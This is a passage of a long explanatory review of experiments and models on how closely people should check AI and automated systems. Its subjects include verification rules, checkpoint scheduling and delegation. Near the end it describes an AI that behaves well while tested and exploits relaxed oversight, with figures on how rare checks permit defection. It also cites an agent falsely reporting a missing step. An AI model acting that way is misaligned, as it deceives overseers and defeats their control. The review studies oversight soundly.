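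In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had looked at and what it had shown. Four of the five students who had opened all the necessary readings and still followed the aid could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much too low. The fourth could not recall how two of the readings compared. The fifth knew the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had similar trouble recalling the readings.

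Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The recall evidence comes from only four people, who were questioned after they had decided. They may have noticed the low flow, explained it away, and later remembered a value that fitted their decision. The researchers think this is unlikely because the students were well trained and the readings were unambiguous. The timings from the first experiment also count against it, since someone who noticed a contradiction would probably have paused over it.

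A record that someone opened the evidence does not show that they used it. If an employer required staff to open the source behind every AI answer and logged their clicks, 11 of the students who followed the wrong advice would have met the requirement every time.

The aid still improved the joint result. Students with an aid diagnosed close to 100% of the first 18 faults correctly, compared with about 91% for students working by hand, and they were faster. While dealing with faults, students whose aid carried out the whole repair also did better at their own task of keeping carbon dioxide records. If all 19 faults count equally, the aided students got about 98% right and the others about 91%. On these figures, the aid would have done more harm than good only if misdiagnosing the last fault were over four times as harmful as misdiagnosing one of the others, which could easily be true in a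 real spacecraft.

### Do people work better with a weaker AI?

If people stop paying attention when an AI is good, a worse AI might make a better partner. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, models this argument mathematically and tests it on professional recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good. The recruiter uses a signal from the AI to work out the probability that the candidate is good, and can either decide based on that probability or make an effort, at a cost C, to find out the truth. A correct decision is worth 1, so making the effort is worth 1 − C. The effort is worthwhile only when the probability is between C and 1 − C.

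Suppose C is 0.1. The recruiter investigates a candidate who is 70% likely to be good, but accepts one who is 95% likely to be good without investigating, and is wrong about one in 20 such candidates. A more accurate AI gives strong signals like this more often, so the recruiter investigates less and makes some mistakes that they would have avoided with a useless AI, because they would have investigated everyone. In the model, a recruiter who underestimates the AI also makes better decisions, because they investigate more.

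This works so neatly because people in the model who make an effort always find the truth. Dell'Acqua made that assumption for simplicity and argues that the same tension would remain if effort only improved accuracy. But the size of the improvement matters. Someone who is right 72% of the time when they try hard has little reason to overrule an AI that is right 85% of the time, unless they have information the AI lacks.

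In the experiment, 181 recruiters each judged 44 applications for a software job, picking out candidates whose mathematical ability was above a certain level. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which candidates qualified. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Some recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and the instructions told them roughly how accurate it was. The recruiters first judged 12 practice applications with feedback. The results below are estimates from the remaining 32 applications, adjusted for differences between the recruiters. Dell’Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

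| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application | How often recruiters followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 s | n/a |
| 75% | 75.4% | 30 s | 53% |
| 85% | 74.4% | 19 s | 74% |
| 100% | 84.8% | 19 s | 85% |

Recruiters with the weakest AI spent about 50% more time on each application, and this difference is well supported. However, they did not clearly open more of the information in each application (p = 0.29).

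Recruiters with the weaker AI were one percentage point more accurate than those with the 85% AI, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also took account of the recruiters' confidence, they were ahead by about 0.2 points, which is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 article from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, overstated this uncertain difference when it called the results "clear and striking" and told executives that recruiters with the weaker AI had outperformed those with the better one.

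Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects to the comparison itself. Recruiters with the 85% AI could have been right 85% of the time by accepting every recommendation, but they changed enough of them to lower their accuracy to 74%. Recruiters with the 75% AI worked harder and matched its accuracy. On this view, the recruiters with the better AI should have relied on it more.

The table also gives a rough estimate of how many errors the recruiters caught. In every 100 applications, the 75% AI made 25 errors. Recruiters working with it rejected about 24 of these, but also about 23 of its 75 correct recommendations. The 85% AI made 15 errors, and recruiters working with it rejected about 8 of them, along with about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. The first group caught a much larger share of the AI's errors but also rejected more good advice, so the two groups ended up with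 almost the same accuracy. However, the two AIs made different mistakes, and the weaker AI's may have been easier to spot.

Unneeded wariness most clearly hurt performance among the recruiters who used the perfect AI. They knew it was almost always right but still went against it about 15% of the time, and every one of those decisions was wrong.

Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions said the better AI performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the weaker one performed "well" with "some" mistakes, so it is unclear whether the recruiters responded to these words or to the accuracy figures. He is more confident about the effect on time and effort.

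The recruiters had no other task competing for their time, so the extra ten seconds were not much of a burden. In a team where the person has other work to do, ten more seconds on each of the AI's outputs would be worthwhile only if they raised accuracy by more than one percentage point.

The life-support experiment is better evidence that wariness helps, because students who had seen an early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis less often. They had learned to diagnose the faults by hand, and in the first experiment students working alone got about nine in ten right. Students who doubted a diagnosis could therefore usually find the right one, which doubtful recruiters often could not do.

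### Wrong advice about easy cases

When an AI gives people a wrong answer, they may get it wrong too, even if they could have reached the right answer alone. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested this in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, using an AI that predicted medical emergencies. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 of the participants were nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and only 12 were licensed nurses.

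Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They could always see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. In some cases they also saw the AI's prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care. In others they saw the AI's highlights on the relevant data, both of these, or neither.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes research that scored participants by how well their concern separated emergencies from other cases. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. On this measure, a 100% fall means people were equally concerned about both kinds of patient, and a 120% fall means they were slightly more concerned about the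 patients who were not in danger.

Some of the AI's worst predictions were about cases that participants judged easily without it. Participants could see the data, and the highlights sometimes pointed to evidence against the prediction, but neither helped much. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

Further analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, and that the AI changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers don't attribute the result to laziness or to a decision to let the AI do the work. If they are right, telling nurses to look harder may not help much. But the study measured the quality of people's judgements, not how closely they examined the data, so it doesn't show whether those who checked more were better protected from the AI's errors.

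Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder found a similar pattern in a 2001 experiment, described by Manzey and colleagues, in which an aid gave pilots information about ice on the aircraft. Correct information improved the pilots' decisions, but pilots given incorrect information did worse than those with no aid, even though the way the aircraft felt contradicted the information.

Hospitals may still be better off with such systems despite these results. The largest drops in performance came from the cases where the AI was most misleading, and the effect over a whole ward depends on how often such cases occur. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a study in which CONCERN, an early-warning system for hospital patients, shortened the average stay by more than half a day and reduced the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, by 7.5%.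 These results carry more weight than ratings of old cases because they come from nurses and the AI working together on real patients. But the study compared using the system with usual care, so it shows that the combination can help without showing how closely nurses should check the system. An average benefit could also hide harm to some patients from wrong predictions.

### Adding an AI to a team

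When people and an AI act at the same time, the team can do worse even if the AI is good at its part. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2023) had people play a video game in which partners collect ingredients for a recipe without getting in each other's way. In a 2024 interview with Harvard Business Review, Kogut said that the game's AI, playing alone, collected an average of 7.5 ingredients a round, compared with 6.4 for people, and that only 3% of people beat it.

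The experiment had 110 two-person teams. After six rounds, an AI replaced one member in some of them. In the next round, those teams collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both members. The gap then halved, and by the last of the six remaining rounds it had disappeared. Performance fell most in the least skilled players' teams, while the most skilled players' teams collected slightly more than before.

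Kogut thinks that playing with an AI made the game less sociable and so reduced people's motivation, effort and trust. Kogut also reports more coordination failures. A simpler explanation for part of the drop is that any new partner disrupts a pair who have practised together, and the comparison teams had no new partner. The quick recovery would fit this. Kogut points out that all-human teams playing alongside the mixed ones also did worse at first, although their own members had not changed. But these teams also had to adjust to the new player, because they shared the screen with it and had to avoid colliding with it.

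The University of Newcastle's *The best team player* (2023) reports that pairs of people beat human-AI pairs in another game, similar to Pong, even though the researchers had matched the AI's skill to that of the human players. People were also better at understanding and adjusting to their partner.

In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) had teams of three steer a spacecraft through a series of rings in virtual reality. One member controlled left and right, another controlled up and down, and the third controlled the speed. In 10 teams, all three were ordinary participants. In 12 others, the third member was an experimenter who knew the task well. The researchers told the two participants that she was an advanced AI called Alice, and she spoke through a device that altered her voice.

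Teams with Alice, the AI teammate, passed through significantly fewer rings than all-human teams. Their two human members pressed their controls more often and talked less than people in the same roles in all-human teams. They trusted Alice more with each of the three sessions, but their teams' results did not catch up. Qin and colleagues suggest that people made extra corrections because they thought the AI's flying wasn't good enough.

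The experiment can't show that the word "AI" alone made the teams worse. Alice used an ordinary monitor while everyone else wore a headset, and she had practised while the third member of an all-human team was new to the task. She also controlled the speed. If she flew faster or slower than a beginner would, the others may have needed more corrections whatever they believed about her. The researchers had to leave out 13 of the 23 all-human teams, mostly because of technical problems, but only one of the 13 teams with Alice. A fair test would have the same person play the same part in every team and change only what the others believed about that person.

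All of these game experiments measured the joint result, but not how closely people watched their partner or how many of its errors they caught. They show that working with an AI worsens the joint result even when the AI is skilled, but not that less monitoring would have reduced this effect.

### What happens across many studies

A broader review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

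The researchers measured the differences using Hedges' g, which gives the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). For example, if a person scores 60 alone and an AI scores 80, a combined score of 75 is much better than the person's but worse than the AI's.

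People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the start (g = 0.46), but they did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one set of experiments in the review, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People got 55% of the hotel reviews right alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They got 81% of the birds right alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI did alone.

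Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the results for the recruiters and the life-support students. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as someone verifying that output would. They did not record how carefully people checked, so the results don't show whether people trusted the AI too much or too little.

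The kind of task also mattered. Combining people and AI led to losses when the task was to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27), but showed signs of a gain when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain could be due to chance, because only 34 of the results came from creation tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference to the joint result.

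Comparing a team with the better of its members is a strict test. It assumes that someone knows in advance which member is better and is free to use the AI alone. A hospital may have legal or ethical reasons to keep a person in charge, and then it is more useful to ask whether the AI helps that person. The comparison also leaves out the time people save or lose.

Later work qualifies the review's average but does not overturn it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the review and found that most experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions were right. Experiments that gave this feedback tended to have better joint results, though the evidence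 is tentative. If the effect is real, some of the losses occur because people never learn which of the AI's answers they should have doubted.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating follow-up to the 2024 review, covers far more studies. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person and the AI working separately (g = −0.35). This loss looks larger than in 2024, but both estimates are uncertain enough that it may not have grown. Most experiments in the earlier review used older kinds of AI, so the repeated result suggests that generative AI has not removed the problem. Results varied so much between studies that neither average is a good prediction for a particular team.

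### When monitoring helps and when it doesn't

Whether the person can recognise an error seems to matter most. Researchers have tested this fairly well for the number of errors people catch. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people missed most of the errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. The evidence is less direct for how well the person and AI perform together, because the people who did well with AI in the 2024 review differed from the others in their tasks as well as their skill. The nurse study also suggests that someone who can judge a case correctly alone may still fail to recognise a wrong answer to it once the AI has given one.

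Good studies have also tested the effects of workload, but they mainly measured how many errors people caught and how well they did their own task. In the drone study and the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people missed failures mainly when other work competed for their attention. If closer monitoring takes time from that work, the team's performance depends on how valuable the work was.

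Several experiments have varied how often the AI errs. When errors are common, each check is more likely to find one, and people take more care, as the recruiters did. When errors are rare, people who doubt the AI will mostly change right answers to wrong ones, unless they are good at telling the two apart. The recruiters are the only participants for whom both the AI's error rate and the team's result are known at several levels of accuracy, but the wording of their instructions changed along with the error rate.

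The seriousness of an error is the factor researchers have tested least. Ebinger and colleagues found that drivers watched the road more in dangerous conditions, but did not measure whether this prevented accidents. Most of the other experiments counted every error equally or paid small bonuses for accuracy, which hides the cases where close monitoring would be easiest to justify. If one of the dispatcher's misdirected ambulances was on its way to a cardiac arrest, catching the mistake could be worth making five callers with minor injuries wait.

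None of these experiments both varied how closely people were told to monitor and measured the errors they caught, their performance on their own work and the team's overall result. Stasch and Mack came closest by telling people to put the automated task first in bad weather, but they had no common scale for weighing better takeovers against worse results on the other tasks.

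## How often should a person check the AI?

An observer has to know how much checking would have been right before calling someone complacent or overcautious. A missed error doesn't prove complacency, because a person who sensibly checks one output in five will let some errors through.

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to research on complacency because calling operators complacent blamed them for failing to detect signals when the fault may lie in "poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). By their standard, a person is complacent only if they look less often than the best possible strategy for dividing attention requires, regardless of what they miss.

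*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this idea to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty, but they became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit with complacency. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Under the simpler rule below, a machine that rarely fails needs less watching, as most people would expect. Whether someone counts as complacent can therefore depend on which standard a researcher picks.

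### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the programmer is deciding whether to check one of her AI agent's database changes. Let p be the chance that the change is wrong, d the chance that her check would catch the error, and L the extra loss if the error gets through. The cost of the check, c, includes any harm to her own task. Her expected costs are:

without a check: p × L

with a check: c + p × (1 − d) × L

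The check is worthwhile when the second figure is lower than the first, which means when

p × d × L > c

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes, including the time she needs to find her place on the payment page again. If the check catches 80% of errors, and a missed error takes 30 minutes to repair, checking saves an average of p × 24 minutes of repairs, where p is the chance of an error. Checking therefore saves time overall when p is above 8.3%.

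The threshold depends heavily on the stakes and her workload. If a wrong change could destroy ten hours of work, it is worth checking whenever p is above 0.4%. If a deadline on the payment page makes each interruption three times as disruptive, an ordinary change is worth checking only when p is above 25%.

The rule also ignores the harm that checking can do when the AI is right. This omission can be serious, since the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment rejected many correct recommendations. If the programmer wrongly rejects 5% of good changes and each rejection wastes 10 minutes, her threshold for checking rises from 8.3% to 10.2%.

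This rule is for verification, where there is a particular output to check. When she is monitoring a continuous process, she has to decide how long to wait between looks. Suppose errors begin at a rate of λ per hour, each does h of damage per hour until she notices it, and every look reveals any error. If she looks every T hours, an error lasts T/2 hours on average, so looking and damage together cost about c/T + λhT/2 per hour. That total is lowest when

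T = √(2c / λh)

If an AI makes one error every ten hours, each error causes 30 minutes of damage for every hour it goes unnoticed, and each check takes 1 minute, a person should check about every 49 minutes. If errors become four times as common, the person should check about every 24 minutes, which is only twice as often.

### How much one error should change

An error gives the programmer a reason to raise her estimate of p, but the more experience the estimate rests on, the less she should raise it. Her estimate might carry as much weight as having seen 1 error in 20 actions, or 5 errors in 100. Both put p at 5%, but a new error should change the second estimate less. To update either one, she adds each new action to the action count and each new error to the error count.

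| | Belief worth 1 in 20 | Belief worth 5 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| After one error | 2/21 = 9.5% | 6/101 = 5.9% |
| After 1 correct action | 2/22 = 9.1% | 6/102 = 5.9% |
| After 2 correct actions | 2/23 = 8.7% | 6/103 = 5.8% |
| After 3 correct actions | 2/24 = 8.3% | 6/104 = 5.8% |
| After 19 correct actions | 2/40 = 5.0% | 6/120 = 5.0% |

With the looser belief, she should start checking after the error, and three correct actions would bring her back to the break-even point. With the firmer belief, it would take four errors in a row to justify checking. Two people who see the same error can therefore both be right even if only one of them starts checking.

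An error also changes what she should do only if it moves p across the threshold. If a wrong change could waste ten hours, she should already have been checking when p was 5%. A sudden burst of checking after an error is therefore hard to interpret, because it may be a sensible response to new evidence or a sign that the person had been checking too little before.

In both columns, 19 correct actions cancel one error, because the number depends only on the starting error rate, not on how firm the belief is. That is close to the roughly 20 correct diagnoses that made up for an early failure in the life-support experiment.

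### When errors come in clusters

The table assumes that each action has the same chance of being wrong. If errors cluster, a recent error is better evidence about the next action than an old one. Suppose an error raises the chance that the next change is wrong from the usual 5% to 20%, and the excess halves with each change after that. The next four changes then have error rates of 20%, 12.5%, 8.8% and 6.9%, and the programmer should check the first three. This holds even if her belief is worth 5 in 100, because the next few changes can be riskier than average even when she is sure of the average.

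Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, looked for such clusters in two sets of records. In one coding session, the agent tried to read a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing from code it had already inspected, but the step was plainly there.

Across 78 test sessions with 52 such incidents, a statistical model that used recent incidents predicted new ones better than a model without that history. The gain was equivalent to giving each incident about a fifth more probability. History also helped predict failures in 950 runs of a different set of tasks. The analysis was exploratory, and the labels for the coding errors were provisional. The incidents might cluster because some sessions are harder than others, or because one error causes the next. Either explanation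 gives a supervisor reason to check after an error, but only the second implies that correcting the error will prevent more.

Yan and colleagues then simulated a supervisor who could direct the work or leave the AI to run alone. When they raised the strength with which errors trigger further errors from 50% to 150% of its baseline, the share of time under human control rose from 0.9% to 73.6%. When they raised the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its baseline, that share fell from 76.0% to 13.7%. These figures are for runs that began with the AI in control, and they depend on parameters the researchers chose. The simulated supervisor also learned of every incident promptly, which a busy person would not.

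### What unchecked work hides

Once p falls below the programmer's threshold and she stops checking, she gets little new evidence about the agent and may not notice if an update makes it worse.

A check can therefore be worth more than the error it might catch, because it also helps her decide whether to check later work. Suppose she thinks an updated agent has a 20% chance of being bad, with an error rate of 20%, and an 80% chance of being good, with an error rate of 2%. The average p is then 5.6%, so any single check is expected to take more time than it saves by catching an error. But if 200 changes are still to come, she can check the first ten, then check all the rest if she has found an error and none if she hasn't. On average, the first ten checks lose her about 7 minutes, but what she learns from them saves about 53 minutes later.

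This is a reason to check a new or recently changed system more often than the simple rule suggests, and to keep checking it occasionally afterwards. The information from these checks is less useful when little work remains or when errors soon become obvious.

### Where to put checkpoints in a long task

An agent's steps often build on each other, so an error at step 2 may ruin steps 3 to 10. Even if each step has a 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time.

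In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use commercial agents. Most participants checked the result, then searched the history from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the later steps. Seven of the eight were dissatisfied with checking only at the end.

Their model chooses checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. For each possible gap between checkpoints, it adds the time to confirm the result to the expected time to find an error and redo the work after it. Longer gaps mean fewer confirmations, but a longer search and more rework if something is wrong. The model starts from the last step, which is always checked, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from each earlier step.

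The model assumes that outputs are clearly right or wrong, that one error spoils every later step, and that people always recognise an error when they inspect it (d = 1 in the checking rule). The only loss it counts is time. Zhou and colleagues suggest using published test results as the starting belief about each step's chance of success, then updating it by counting, as in the table above. They don't specify how much weight the starting belief should have.

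Forty-eight people tested the schedule with simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checkpoints and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a reduction of 13.5%. When the error came early, the checkpoints reduced the time by about 29%. They made almost no difference for errors in the middle and added 4.5% to the time for late ones. Most participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints.

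Every trial in that comparison seems to have contained an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would have no errors, and extra checkpoints would only slow those runs down. But first errors should come early more often than late, which favours checkpoints.

A larger problem for human-AI teams is that participants had no other work. Waiting for the agent took up 78% of their time, and the model counts all of it as lost time. The programmer could work on her payment page while she waits. She would then lose less time to rework and more to each interruption, so her best number of checkpoints is probably lower than the model calculates.

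### Early reviews, then longer gaps

A person can review an AI's work to explain what they want, as well as to find mistakes. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) model an agent that has only partial information about the person's intentions and drifts further from them the longer it works alone. They ask where in the work to place a fixed number of reviews.

Suppose a job has six stages, with one review at the end and one earlier. Drift is 1 in the first stage after the start or a review, 2 in the next, and so on. If reading takes no effort, the best place for the earlier review is halfway, after stage 3, which gives a total drift of 12, compared with 13 after stage 2 and 16 after stage 1.

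Now suppose that each stage in the draft adds to the effort of reviewing it, so a review after stage 3 means reading all three stages. If the effort of reading one stage outweighs one unit of drift, it is better to review after stage 2, and if it outweighs three units, after stage 1. Luo and Ding prove more generally that if reviews take more effort as the work grows, the gap before each review should never shrink from one review to the next. If the effort rises steeply enough, all the reviews should come at the very start.

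Luo and Ding's result depends on people rereading the whole draft at each review. Zhou and colleagues instead assume that a person looks only at the steps since the last checkpoint. This is closer to how a programmer works when she reads each database change separately. In her case, nearly even spacing between reviews works best, according to Luo and Ding's own mathematics.

Luo and Ding tested six schedules on ten-stage jobs. Agents wrote literature reviews for 40 papers and built 10 web pages. Language models played the human reviewers and scored the results out of 10. The reading column counts tokens, which are words or parts of words.

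| Reviews after stages | Literature review: quality | Literature review: tokens read | Web page: quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 |

Any review was much better than none. For the literature reviews, timing made almost no difference to quality, so reviewing early mainly reduced the amount of reading. For the web pages, a schedule with widening gaps scored highest, but the nearly even schedule beat the other widening one. The nearly even schedule satisfies the theorem because its gaps of 2, 3 and 3 never shrink. Only the last schedule violates it, and that schedule let the agent run for seven stages without review. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about the best spacing, and they provide no evidence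 about how people perform, since people get tired and lose their place.

### Whose loss counts?

If an error gets through, the programmer may lose 30 minutes, while her employer loses a day's sales. A check that isn't worth her time can therefore still be worthwhile for her employer.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this conflict in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI without checking, or delegate it and check the result. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task themselves. The worker chooses the option that is best for them, and the employer bears the consequences.

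With the illustrative values used by Huang and colleagues, a small increase in the effort of working by hand can make a worker switch abruptly to delegating everything to the AI. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 points from success and loses 6 from failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12 and bears 30% of the worker's effort. For a worker who is too poor at finding the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile, delegating is worth 3.1 points and working by hand is worth 4.5 points minus the effort. This worker does the task by hand if the effort is 1.3 points but delegates everything if it is 1.5, which lowers the employer's result from about 7.1 points to 4.9.

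A more accurate AI can lower the success rate. Suppose the effort of doing a task by hand takes 1 point off the worker's payoff. With an AI that succeeds 65% of the time, the worker still does the task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, delegating is worth 3.8 points to the worker and manual work only 3.5, so the worker delegates without checking and success falls to 70%. A colleague who could catch 83% of the original AI's errors and redo those tasks would raise success to about 87%. AI therefore widens the gap between people who are good at checking and people who aren't, even though nobody in the model is lazy or mistaken.

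In one extension of the model, workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy delegate more often when they shouldn't. In another, workers have too little time or attention to check thoroughly.

Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to real data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got 17 cases completely right alone and 15 with AI, but took about 117 seconds per case with AI, compared with 173 alone. The difference of two cases could easily be due to chance, and the exercise does not test the model's predictions.

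### When trust pays, and when it is exploited

The models so far treat errors as accidents. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, ask what happens when a partner could exploit reduced monitoring. They define trust as checking less, so they treat it as a behaviour rather than the attitude Lee and See describe.

In the simulations, two players meet for an average of 50 rounds, and in each round they cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point, and mutual defection earns nothing. Players lose points each time they check what their partner did. One strategy, tit-for-tat, checks every round and copies the partner's last move. The trusting strategy does the same until it has seen three cooperative rounds, then checks at random a quarter of the time. If it catches a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently. Players copy the strategies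 that earn more, so those strategies spread.

Trust can succeed because it saves points that would be spent on checking. At 0.25 points per check, tit-for-tat checks every round and spends 12.5 points over 50 rounds, while the trusting strategy spends about 3.7 with a cooperative partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting against a cooperator earns the most points, trust was the most successful strategy at intermediate checking costs. When checks were very expensive, players who always defected became the most common.

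Trusting players also cope better with honest mistakes. One accidental defection can start a cycle of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players, but a trusting player often doesn't see the defection and so doesn't retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust increased cooperation most when players made accidental errors 2% to 3% of the time.

An exploiter cooperates until the checks become rare, then defects every time. If the partner checks a quarter of the rounds, the exploiter gets away with about four defections on average. Each defection earns at most 2 points, so the exploiter would have done better to keep cooperating for the other 47 rounds. If the partner checks only 4% of the rounds, the exploiter gets away with about 21 defections, worth up to 43 points, and defecting earns almost as much as cooperating. Defecting is more attractive when few rounds remain, because the exploiter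 has less future cooperation to lose.

Perret and colleagues compare this exploiter to an AI system that behaves well while developers test it and pursues other goals once they relax their oversight. Something similar can happen even if the AI has no strategy. A programmer may learn to trust an agent on simple changes and then give it harder ones, so the agent makes more errors just as she stops checking. Reviewing mostly at the start of a job makes sense when most errors come from early misunderstandings, but it can miss both of these problems later on. Adding random checks later in the job helps protect against both.

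The simulated players never regain lost trust, and they check at a fixed rate after the first three rounds. But a person supervising an AI can forgive a mistake, ask why it happened, or check only the riskiest work.

### Where people depart from these standards

People often adjust their checking in the right direction. Drivers watched the road more when the danger was greater, and recruiters spent longer on applications when their AI was less accurate. Perret and colleagues describe an earlier investment game in which people monitored their partner less when information cost money, and less in later rounds.

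The right amount of checking is harder to judge. In the life-support experiment, opening a reading took one click and a wrong repair could be serious, so students who opened almost every reading were not being overcautious. The drivers' only other activity was an optional video, so if a real crash had been possible, they should hardly have looked away, whether or not the car had swerved. But a crash in a simulator does no harm, so we can't use the rule to tell whether they were complacent without knowing what loss they had in mind.

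Some departures are clearer. When participants in Stasch and Mack's experiment were told in a weather forecast to put one task first, they looked more often at the automation for that task, which never failed. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people wanted few checks on the shopping task because it seemed trivial, although the agent often got it wrong. They seem to have judged p by how easy the job would be for a person.

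The models also treat a person's skill at checking as constant, but people tire and detect fewer problems the longer they watch. If the programmer's chance of catching an error falls from 80% to 50%, her threshold for checking rises from 8.3% to 13.3%. Under the rule, then, she should check less when she is tired. That is right if her only options are to check now or not at all, because a poor check is worth little, but she could also rest first or ask someone else to check.

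Most of the models also ignore the penalty for switching between tasks. Yan and colleagues do include one for each handover, and in their simulation a higher penalty made the supervisor stay longer with the current arrangement. Switching may take up most of the programmer's checking time. If she spends 1.5 of her 2 minutes leaving the payment page and finding her place again, four separate checks take 8 minutes, but four checks in one sitting take only 3.5. Checking in batches of four is then worthwhile whenever p is above 3.6%. If she expects 5 errors in 100 changes, she should not interrupt her work to check a single change, even after an error, but she should check every change at her next break. This works only if finding errors later does little extra harm. If the agent builds each change on the last, the loss from an early error grows while she finishes her own task.

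## What happens when people supervise AI agents at work?

When the programmer pauses work on her payment page to check the agent's work, she may find thirty changed files and a summary reporting success. An error could be a single wrong line that looks normal. To find it, she has to work out what the code should do, how the agent tried to do it, and which case it might have got wrong. She would already know most of this if she had written the code herself. The drone pilots, by contrast, only had to check whether a gauge was in its safe range.

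An agent may stop to ask for permission many times in an afternoon. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, and a dangerous one looks much like the rest.

### Defects that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people find errors of this kind. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent to write six short functions. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect that the tests did not catch. Participants' code had to pass the supplied tests before they could submit it, but the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

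In one task, the agent wrote code to total a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). They rarely failed through lack of effort. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the required tests. The 43 failures happened at different points:

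| What the participant did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

The five who had the evidence in front of them resemble the life-support students who opened the right readings and still followed the wrong diagnosis. But most of the failures came earlier, because people never thought of the case that would have revealed the defect. Programmers have to invent the test that would produce the evidence, whereas the students could find it by opening every reading.

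After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their code met all the requirements. For 34 of the 43 solutions that failed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first of two rounds of three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, so many learned that they had submitted faulty code. Average confidence on the silent-defect tasks hardly changed between rounds, from 4.17 to 4.09.

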